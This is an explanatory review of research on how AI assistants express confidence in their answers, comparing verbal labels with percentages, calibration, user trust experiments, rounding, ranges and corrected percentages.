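Warren and colleagues suggest that assistants should perhaps err on the side of low confidence, because people mind following bad advice more than missing good advice. But if an assistant said "70%" about answers that were right 90% of the time, a user with the 80% threshold from the earlier example would waste time checking all of them.

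### Limits of the comparison

The labels and percentages may not have expressed the same amount of confidence. If readers took "high" to mean 90% and "low" to mean 40%, the labels would have expressed an average confidence of 65%, compared with 57.5% for the percentages. Readers could trust labels more simply because the labels expressed more confidence.

The confidence sentences are even harder to compare with percentages, because they were shown with source icons and no group saw a percentage with icons. The paper reports no significant difference between the group that saw sentences with icons and the group that saw icons alone. The only clean comparison between words and numbers is between the one-word label and the percentage, and a one-word label is very different from a hedge in conversation.

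Distrusting "85%" was sensible in this experiment because the number was unrelated to whether the answer was right. If the percentages had matched how often the chatbot's answers were right, lower trust in them would have been a disadvantage.

Participants saw only one answer each, so they could not learn how often answers given with "85%" confidence were right. Regular users would need to know that to decide how much weight to give the figure.

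### Medical answers

In Warren and colleagues' May 2025 survey of AI users, about 81% recalled receiving a false or inaccurate answer in the previous 30 days. Respondents rated chatbots' answers an average of 3.4 out of 5 for accuracy and 3.1 for trustworthiness. Only 10% thought chatbots gave them "very much" of the information they needed to judge whether an answer was trustworthy.

Respondents were more likely to consider it important to know when a chatbot was not confident if the stakes were high. The share was 79% for health advice, 59% for everyday questions such as recipes, and 42% for games and entertainment.

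In the experiment, participants trusted the medical answers least. Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence statements also had weaker effects on trust in these answers, but their tests found no significant evidence that the effect of high or low confidence depended on the topic. The medical answers, about the dose of a blood pressure drug, ended by advising the reader to consult a professional, whether or not the display expressed doubt. That advice may itself have lowered trust, and few participants could have known the correct dose.

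### A chatbot for emergencies

In *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, Kellij and Kerstholt tested whether people trust a chatbot more when they know how reliable it is. In their experiment at the Dutch research organisation TNO, 606 people watched a two-minute video in which a first responder asks a chatbot about a burning building. The chatbot used either human-like or machine-like language.

Before the video, one group read nothing about the chatbot's reliability. A second group read that about 75% of the chatbot's information was certain. The third group read the same statement and saw certain information in dark blue and uncertain information in light blue. No group saw a verbal confidence statement, so the study provides no comparison between verbal and numeric statements.

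| Reliability information | Trust (1–7), human-like chatbot | Trust (1–7), machine-like chatbot | Recalled receiving it | Average guess at reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.97 | 4.94 | 16% | 69% |
| "About 75%" | 4.73 | 4.71 | 51% | 70% |
| "About 75%" and colours | 4.81 | 4.77 | 62% | 71% |

Kellij and Kerstholt conclude that neither the reliability information nor the style of language significantly affected trust. For reliability, the paper reports F = 3.14 and p = 0.072, but that F corresponds to a p value of about 0.044, which is significant. The averages in the table fit the paper's conclusion better, because with groups of equal size they would give an F of about 2.5 and a p value of about 0.08.

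One comparison in the paper was statistically significant. People who read nothing about the chatbot's reliability trusted it about a quarter of a point more than those who read only "about 75%" (p = 0.026). Because there were three pairs of groups to compare, this is weak evidence that mentioning the chatbot's fallibility lowers trust.

The last two columns may explain why the effect was so small. Only about half of the people who read "about 75%" remembered receiving any information about reliability. People who had read nothing guessed, on average, that the chatbot was 69% reliable, which was already close to 75%. Reading the figure mostly made people's guesses less spread out. A figure of 30% or 99% might have had a larger effect.

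The paper also describes the 75% in different ways. In the instructions, it is the share of the information that was certain, but elsewhere it is the chance that the chatbot is correct or the certainty of the dark blue passages. Much the same ambiguities came up in the interviews about "85%".

The reliability information also had no significant effect on how likely participants said they would be to send a team into the building, wait for help or do nothing. Participants watched someone else's conversation and never learned whether the chatbot had been right. The analysis excluded 445 of the 1,051 people who finished the questionnaire, most of them for going through the instructions or the video too quickly.

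### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

Research on human advisers suggests that how an assistant words its doubt may matter more than whether it uses a number. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice about uncertain events such as baseball games. Some advisers began with "I am not sure, but", while others spoke confidently. The advice itself was either certain ("the Cubs will win") or uncertain.

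Participants thought less of advisers who said they were not sure. But they did not mind when confident advisers gave a range of scores, gave a team a 57% chance of winning, or said one team was "more likely" to win. When choosing between two advisers, participants were more likely to choose the one whose advice was uncertain.

People accepted doubt about the game, whether expressed in words or numbers, but not an adviser's doubt about themselves. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) mentions one exception, which is that people disliked it when a confident adviser added "probably". This complicates the case for using words, since "probably" is one of the phrases an assistant is most likely to use.

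Something similar may apply to AI. Kellij and Kerstholt cite Kim and colleagues' finding that "I'm not sure, but…" lowered people's confidence in an AI search engine, while "It's not clear, but…" did not seem to. An assistant might therefore keep more trust by saying "there is an 80% chance that this is right" than by saying "I am only 80% sure", although none of these studies compared those two statements.

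Advice that expresses uncertainty can still persuade people. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) added confidence intervals, which are ranges showing how far off an estimate might be, to advisers' numerical forecasts. In all but one of the studies that compared forecasts with and without an interval, people were at least slightly more likely to adopt the adviser's forecast over their own when it had one, though not every difference was statistically significant.

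These results may not extend to factual questions. People know that a baseball game could go either way, so an adviser who admits this seems well informed. A user who asks when the Suez Canal opened knows there is a definite answer and may take doubt as ignorance. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who think reflectively saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. Reflective thinking made no such difference when the situation was highly certain.

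### Ranges and warnings around statistics

The advantage of numbers is clearest in research on news and official statistics. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, participants read a short text about unemployment in the United Kingdom, tigers in India or global temperatures.

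The text on unemployment gave an estimate of 1,484,000 people. One group saw nothing else. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". These were the average ratings across the three topics:

| Added to the figure | Perceived uncertainty | Trust in the figure | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|---|
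| Nothing | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Sentence | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Across all four experiments, the sentence lowered trust in the figure by 0.55 standard deviations and the range lowered it by 0.15. Trust in the source fell by 0.21 with the sentence and hardly at all with the range.

But the range showed that the estimate was probably within about 5% of the truth, while readers of the sentence had to guess how wrong it might be. They perceived much more uncertainty, and in an exploratory analysis, perceived uncertainty accounted for the loss of trust. A phrase that conveyed as much doubt as the range might not have reduced trust any more than the range did.

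A phrase that conveys the right amount of doubt may be hard to find. In the second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues replaced "somewhat" with "slightly" or "a lot", and perceived uncertainty did not change significantly. Readers seemed to react more to the admission of doubt than to its size. Calling the figure "estimated" did not lower trust, but it did not make the figure seem more uncertain either.

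The researchers also tested 1,531 readers of a BBC News website article about unemployment. Adding "an estimated" to the headline rate of 3.9%, with or without a range of 3.7 to 4.1%, did not significantly change trust in the figure or in the statisticians. The article did not include the more explicit warning that had lowered trust in the online experiments.

Kerr and colleagues repeated the comparison early in the COVID-19 pandemic with 10,519 people in 12 countries. The figure was the share of infected people in their seventies who needed hospital care, about 17%, with a range of 10 to 34%. Stating the uncertainty in words lowered the figure's perceived trustworthiness by 0.26 points on a seven-point scale, and giving the range lowered it by 0.15. The verbal statement also lowered the source's perceived trustworthiness by 0.12 points, while the range had no significant effect on it. The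 range again reduced trust less than the verbal statement did, but the difference was much smaller than in the earlier experiments.

A second study by Kerr and colleagues suggests that ranges may preserve trust because people hardly take in the uncertainty. Some British participants read a forecast of about 591 deaths a day, and others also saw its range, from 371 to 1,081. Although the upper limit was nearly double the forecast, those who saw the range did not consider the number more uncertain (3.94 out of 7, compared with 3.99 without the range).

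None of these experiments tested phrases such as "likely" or gave the probability that a statement was true. In chat, the nearest equivalent to the range would be a less precise answer, such as "the canal opened between 1868 and 1870". A phrase such as "80% confident" instead gives the chance that a precise answer is right.

### Credibility after a forecast

Whether an adviser uses words or numbers can also affect how people judge the adviser once the outcome is known. Jenkins and colleagues found an advantage for numbers, but they tested only forecasts that seemed wrong in hindsight. Collins and Mandel also tested forecasts that turned out right.

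In the first experiment, 258 people in Canada and the United States imagined consulting a financial adviser. The adviser said that a stock was "unlikely" to rise substantially, had "about a 20% chance" of doing so, was "likely" to do so, or had "about a 70% chance" of doing so. Participants imagined acting on the forecast and then learned whether the price had risen or fallen. They rated the forecast's accuracy, how much blame or credit the adviser deserved, and how far they would trust the adviser in future. The average of these ratings measured credibility.

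The adviser who had said "20%" kept more credibility than the one who had said "unlikely" when the stock rose against the odds ($d$ = 0.96). When the stock fell, the adviser who had said "unlikely" was more credible ($d$ = 0.80). Collins and Mandel attribute both results to the clearer advice that "unlikely" implied. It sounds like a recommendation not to buy, so the adviser gets more credit if the price falls and more blame if it rises.

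Looking only at failures therefore makes numbers seem better for an adviser's reputation than they are. If $q$ is the share of "unlikely" events that happen, the average advantage of the word over the number is roughly

$$0.80(1-q) - 0.96q$$

standard deviations. For a calibrated adviser, $q$ is 0.2 and the word comes out ahead by about 0.45. It stays ahead until $q$ reaches about 0.45, by which point "unlikely" would be a poor description. This is only a rough guide, because the experiment had about 30 people in each group and each of them judged a single forecast.

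Most confidence statements about an assistant's own answers more closely resemble the high-probability forecasts, where the form made no significant difference, because an assistant usually gives the answer it rates most likely to be right.

### Whether the trust is deserved

In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, before participants learned which answers were right, their trust differed at least as much between labels and percentages as between right and wrong answers. A developer who chose labels for this reason might gain a little trust, but trust would probably rise for wrong answers as well as right ones.

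Choosing a confidence level the same way would be more harmful. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the two assistants gave identical answers, but the calibrated assistant's stated confidence averaged 70% and the overconfident assistant's averaged about 90%. High confidence improved people's first impressions, so people surveyed early might well prefer the overconfident assistant.

The result could change after users had checked some answers. A user who checked ten randomly chosen answers from either assistant would find about three mistakes, but would have expected only about one from the overconfident assistant and three from the calibrated one. To measure deserved trust, researchers would have to show participants enough outcomes to notice this difference, then ask whether they trusted the calibrated assistant more.

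## Whether a precise number invites false confidence

Overconfident percentages lead people to follow more wrong advice, at least when they do not find out which advice was wrong. The experiments below that show this tested only percentages, so they leave open whether words would have misled people less. The argument that they would has four steps:

1. People take precision as a sign of knowledge.
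2. Models' percentages are often wrong.
3. Users do not discount the percentages enough.
4. Wrong percentages therefore mislead people more than words would.

The confidence percentages that models give are often too high, but the hedges they write on request tend to be about as badly calibrated. The case against percentages therefore depends on how people react to them.

### Precise answers as a sign of knowledge

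In 2014 Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer asked volunteers to judge how confident other people had been when answering geography questions. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*, volunteers thought people who gave a distance as 20.85 miles were more confident than people who gave it as 21 miles. In a second experiment, 163 people played a game in which they guessed prices with help from an audience. According to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, players saw suggestions such as "$60" or "$63" and then chose who would advise them in later rounds. They preferred people whose suggestions had been more precise.

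Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, found a similar effect when they changed only the unit. They told 90 students that a construction project would take "1 year", "12 months" or "52 weeks", and asked for the earliest and latest likely completion dates. The average gap between the two dates was 140 days for "1 year", 105 for "12 months" and 84 for "52 weeks".

Zhang and Schwarz take their explanation from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that listeners expect speakers to give as much detail as their knowledge supports, and no more. If so, precision should stop mattering when the speaker seems unlikely to know. They tested this by telling 128 people that a new car would go on sale in "2 years" or "104 weeks". When the announcement came from the company's chief research officer, people expected any delay to last 17.6 months after "2 years" but only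 9.6 months after "104 weeks". When it was a rumour from a fan website, they expected 17.4 and 13.8 months, a difference that could be due to chance. In another experiment, the unit stopped mattering when the company making the announcement had falsified its accounts.

People may even prefer a precise answer that they know is wrong. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked participants to rank estimates of quantities. In one example that Zhang and Schwarz describe, the true value was $22.5 billion, and 80% of participants preferred "$18–20 billion", which misses it, to "$20–40 billion", which includes it. The choice is reasonable because the middle of the narrow range is $3.5 billion from the truth, compared with $7.5 billion for the wide one. But this preference rewards advisers who claim more precision than they can support.

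Welsh, Navarro and Begg (2011) found that people's more precise estimates tended to be more accurate, and that precision gave information beyond the confidence people stated. But software can print "83.4%" as easily as "about 80%", so the extra digits may not indicate how accurate its estimate is.

### Precise confidence

These studies all concern precise answers. In chat, the equivalent would be saying that the Suez Canal opened "on 17 November 1869" instead of "in the late 1860s". A confidence percentage estimates how likely an answer is to be right, so its precision should make people rely more on the percentage, but not always on the answer. If "31%" seems better founded than "about 30%", for example, the user has a stronger reason to check the answer.

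The studies also compare precise numbers with rougher ones, not with words like "probably". The last digit of a number may not matter much. Zhang and Schwarz asked 267 people about a car repair that would take "1 month", "30 days" or "31 days". The gap between people's best-case and worst-case estimates was 24.8 days for "1 month", 20.6 for "30 days" and 20.3 for "31 days". Stating the time in days narrowed the gap, but changing 30 to 31 made no clear difference. However, both are the length of a real month, so neither may have sounded rounded. Zhang and Schwarz (2013) argue that the same reasoning should apply to precise and rounded numbers, which would include "83%" and "80%".

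Research on forecasts gives less support to the idea that people take precise confidence as a sign of knowledge. Collins and Mandel describe experiments in which Jenkins and colleagues compared forecasters who said "unlikely", "20%" or "10%–30%". Participants rated all three about equally credible before learning the outcome. When the "unlikely" event occurred, forecasters who had said "20%" or "10%–30%" kept more credibility than those who had said "unlikely". Because the range also had this advantage, precision cannot fully explain why numbers did better.

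In chat, people initially trusted answers with percentages slightly less than answers with confidence labels, which also counts against the idea that precise numbers invite false confidence. Accuracy ratings count against it too, since Warren and colleagues report the same average, 3.66 out of 5, for answers with percentages and answers with "high" or "low" in a chat bubble. These averages could hide an effect, because a precise 85% should raise ratings and a precise 30% should lower them, and the two could cancel out. But the difference in ratings between high-confidence and low-confidence answers was not clearly larger for percentages than for words.

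One of their interviewees, a 17-year-old, did react as the false-precision argument predicts. He said he would feel "more safe and trusting" with a percentage than with a label for a question about a drug. He also said he would want the percentage to be 100% if his own health were at stake, so 85% might not have reassured him.

### When users do not learn the results

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether people notice when an AI's percentages are too high or too low. They asked 126 people to identify photographs of New York, Chicago and San Francisco. For each photograph, participants chose a city, saw the AI's choice and confidence, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%.

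Participants practised on ten photographs without learning the correct answers, then said whether the AI was underconfident, overconfident or well calibrated. Only 11 of the 42 people with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, fewer than the 14 or so expected from random guessing. Most thought its confidence was appropriate, and they did not trust it significantly more or less than people who saw accurate percentages trusted theirs.

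Participants then judged 30 more photographs, again without feedback. The misuse rate, the researchers' measure of following wrong advice, was 41% with the overconfident AI and 28% with the well-calibrated one. Advice from the overconfident AI improved people's accuracy by 7 percentage points, and advice from the well-calibrated one improved it by 12. The underconfident AI led people to reject more of its right answers, and their accuracy improved by less than 7 points.

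The study by Li and colleagues is good evidence that people do not discount inflated confidence enough when they cannot see the results. It is weaker evidence about the effect of precise numbers, because each percentage appeared with a coloured bar and pointer. People could have followed the bar and ignored the exact number. Li and colleagues also defined calibration by average confidence, so even the "well-calibrated" AI may have been overconfident about some answers and underconfident about others.

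In a second experiment, another 126 people got more help. Before the practice photographs, those with the overconfident AI read that its confidence was higher than its accuracy, with an example of an AI that stated 90% confidence but was right 70% of the time. They also learned whether each of their practice answers was right and, at the end, how accurate the AI had been.

With this help, 74% recognised the overconfidence, and the misuse rate was 32% instead of 41%. But people also rejected more right answers, so their accuracy improved by only 8 points, not significantly more than without the help. They trusted the AI's answers less, although these were no less accurate than the well-calibrated AI's. The comparison is between two separate experiments and doesn't separate the effects of the warning and the feedback.

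### When users see confident mistakes

People react more strongly when they learn whether each answer was right. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, studied this with a simulated question-answering system. Participants saw 60 questions, each with the system's answer and a confidence percentage. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned the result. The questions had fictional premises, so participants could not know the answers or look them up.

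After ten ordinary questions, one group saw five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%. They then bet about 5 cents per question, compared with 7 cents in a group that had seen no such mistakes. They also became worse at judging the system, and were right 78% of the time instead of 89%. Their bets stayed lower even though the remaining 45 questions had none of these mistakes.

In a further experiment, a single confident mistake had no clear effect on bets, but more mistakes had a larger effect. Average earnings per question fell from 5.3 cents with no confident mistakes to 4.0 cents after five and 2.9 cents after nine. Mistakes in one subject also reduced trust in the other. When the mistakes were all about mathematics or all about trivia, bets fell by 0.9 cents on that subject and by 0.5 cents on the other.

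Users therefore discount percentages after seeing them fail, and may discount them too much. But the system's ordinary percentages were unusually informative. They ranged from 45% to 85% for right answers and from 20% to 55% for wrong ones, so every answer above 55% was right. By the measures used for the other studies, their AUC was about 0.96 but their ECE was roughly 0.25. Dhuliawala and colleagues call these percentages calibrated because confidence was higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

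Participants could learn that "60%" meant the answer was certain to be right, until five confident mistakes showed otherwise. A mistake at "80%" would be less surprising from a calibrated assistant.

In ordinary use, people discover only some mistakes, often long after reading the answer. They may learn to discount inflated percentages on subjects they know well but continue to accept them on subjects where they cannot judge the answers.

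### Whether words would mislead less

The earlier example of 100 answers shows what is still unproven in the argument that a precise number invites false confidence. A user who accepts any answer that seems at least 75% likely to be right accepts 40 answers from the calibrated assistant, 6 of them wrong, and all 100 from the overconfident one, 30 of them wrong.

The overconfident assistant could instead translate its inflated numbers into phrases, saying "very likely" for 80%, 85% and 90%, and "almost certain" for 95% and 99%. On average, people read these phrases as about 85% and 92%. A user who believes them still accepts all 100 answers and makes the same 30 mistakes.

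Verbal statements help this user only if the user discounts them more heavily than percentages. The assistant could also help by using weaker phrases, but giving lower percentages would help too. The next table shows what happens if the user subtracts a fixed number of points from the overconfident assistant's percentages before applying the 75% threshold.

| Points subtracted | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
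|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| 10 | 80 | 20 | 10 |
| 15 | 60 | 12 | 22 |
| 20 | 40 | 6 | 36 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 70 |

A user who subtracts 20 points makes the same choices as with the calibrated percentages, but one who subtracts 25 rejects everything. Users who are warned only that an assistant is "overconfident" can't tell how many points to subtract. This may be one reason why the people who were warned in Li and colleagues' study rejected more right answers.

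Some evidence suggests that people discount words more than numbers. In Bodenberger and Thommes's lottery experiment, people priced a "likely" chance of winning 200 pence about 23 pence below a matching 75% chance, a gap equivalent to between 11 and 12 percentage points. If users discounted an assistant's phrases by that much, they would treat "very likely" as about 73% instead of 85%. The user in the example would then accept only the 40 "almost certain" answers and make 6 mistakes instead of 30.

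But most of the phrases in that experiment showed no clear discount. Discounting also harms users when the assistant is calibrated. An answer that was 80% likely to be right would seem less than 70% likely, and a user who rejected 20 such answers for that reason would lose 16 right ones to avoid 4 wrong ones.

An experiment could test the argument by giving four groups the same answers with accurate percentages, inflated percentages, accurate phrases or inflated phrases. If the argument is right, inflation should increase acceptance of wrong answers more for percentages than for phrases. Adding a group that saw "83.4%" where another saw "about 80%" would show whether precision itself has an effect. Li and colleagues tested only percentages and suggested comparing them with verbal confidence.

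### Rounding and ranges

Rounding is the simplest way to avoid false precision. Ulmer and colleagues note that people usually accept "50" as a description of 52, but may feel misled if someone describes 50 as "52". An assistant that says "about 80%" therefore claims less precision than one that says "83%". Unnecessary precision can also sound pedantic.

How far to round depends on how many similar answers the developer has checked. If a proportion $p$ of them were right, the number needed to estimate the true rate to within a margin $m$, with 95% confidence, is approximately

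$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}.$$

When about 80% of answers are right, measuring accuracy to within 5 points takes about 250 checked answers, which is enough to justify rounding to the nearest ten. Rounding to the nearest five takes about 980, and giving a whole percentage takes about 24,600. Few developers will have that many checked answers for each confidence level and subject, so "83%" will usually be too precise.

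But rounding does not correct overconfidence. In the example, rounding the overconfident assistant's percentages to the nearest ten would turn 99% into 100%, and the user would still accept every answer.

Rounding also hides the difference between a rough guess and a well-tested estimate that happens to be round. The forum post *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* therefore recommends giving the precise number and saying how resilient it is, meaning how much it might change with more information. An assistant could say "80%, based on 20 similar answers" or "80%, based on 2,000 similar answers". If 16 of 20 answers were right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%, but if 1,600 of 2,000 were right, it is probably between 78% and 82%.

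Showing these ranges would make the difference clear, but a range can be harder to act on. A user who accepts only answers that are at least 75% likely to be correct cannot tell from "58 to 92%" alone whether to accept one. If the best estimate is 80%, accepting the answer is still the better choice on average, however wide the range is. A range is therefore more useful when it is shown with the best estimate.

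Yaniv and Foster found that people prefer narrow ranges, which may also tempt developers to make ranges too narrow. Yaniv and Foster (1997) argue that researchers should judge ranges by how well they serve the people who use them, as well as by how often they contain the true value. An assistant's range has to be based on how often its answers were right when checked. If only half of the answers given with 80% confidence were right, changing "80%" to "75 to 85%" would not help.

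### Past results and corrected percentages

An assistant could instead report how often similar answers have been right, as in "7 in 10 answers like this were right". Using the model's record in place of its own estimate explains the number and also corrects overconfidence.

An assistant that states its confidence as a frequency, such as "7 in 10", should use the same total in every answer. Zhang and Schwarz cite a 1999 study by Pacini and Epstein in which people preferred a gamble with 9 chances in 100 to one with 1 chance in 10, although 1 in 10 is the better chance. Users might similarly think that "68 in 100" expresses more confidence than "7 in 10". Keeping the total at 10 would avoid this but limit the assistant to 11 levels of confidence.

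The harder problem is deciding which answers to group together when recording how often they are right. Answers with the same stated confidence may be right 90% of the time on geography and 60% of the time on medicine. A single record for both would mislead people who ask about either subject. Separate records would be more accurate, but each would contain fewer checked answers.

A developer can also use the record to correct the percentage before showing it. In the example, the developer would change 80% to 50%, 85% to 60%, 90% to 70%, 95% to 80% and 99% to 90%. The user would then accept 40 answers, 6 of them wrong, and would not have to guess how much to discount each percentage. Li and colleagues consider better calibration the fundamental solution.

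A cruder correction could subtract the assistant's average overconfidence, about 20 points, from every percentage. This also works for a user with a 75% threshold, but it lowers 99% to 79%, so a user with an 80% threshold would reject every answer. The correction has to vary with the confidence level.

Accurate percentages might not always lead to the best decisions. Dhuliawala and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues, who adjusted an AI's displayed confidence to suit how people used it and concluded that uncalibrated confidence could improve the joint performance of people and AI. If people react too weakly to confidence, exaggerating it could compensate. But the study did not examine how people respond over time, and users who learn that "95%" means 80% may start to ignore it. An exaggerated percentage would be misleading even if the developer meant well, and Li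 and colleagues warn that developers could also use such adjustments to manipulate people into harmful decisions.

### Withholding the percentage

If a developer cannot correct a percentage, the assistant can leave it out. Omitting the number keeps it from misleading anyone, but Li and colleagues point out that this also removes any useful information it contained. In the example, a user who knew only that 70% of the assistant's answers were right could not identify the 40 worth accepting at a 75% threshold, and would have to accept all 100 or none.

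Whether to withhold the confidence score therefore depends on how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. If its AUC is close to 0.5, hiding it loses almost no information. The overconfident assistant in the example has an AUC of 0.69, so its percentages are worth correcting. If the developer has checked too few answers to correct them but knows that higher scores usually go with right answers, the assistant could still say which answers it is less sure about.

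Users may treat an answer without any confidence statement as certain, so hiding the number does not ensure caution. The overconfident assistant's user would make the same 30 mistakes without the number if they accepted every answer. When an assistant has no reliable confidence score for a question, it could say so and suggest a source to check.
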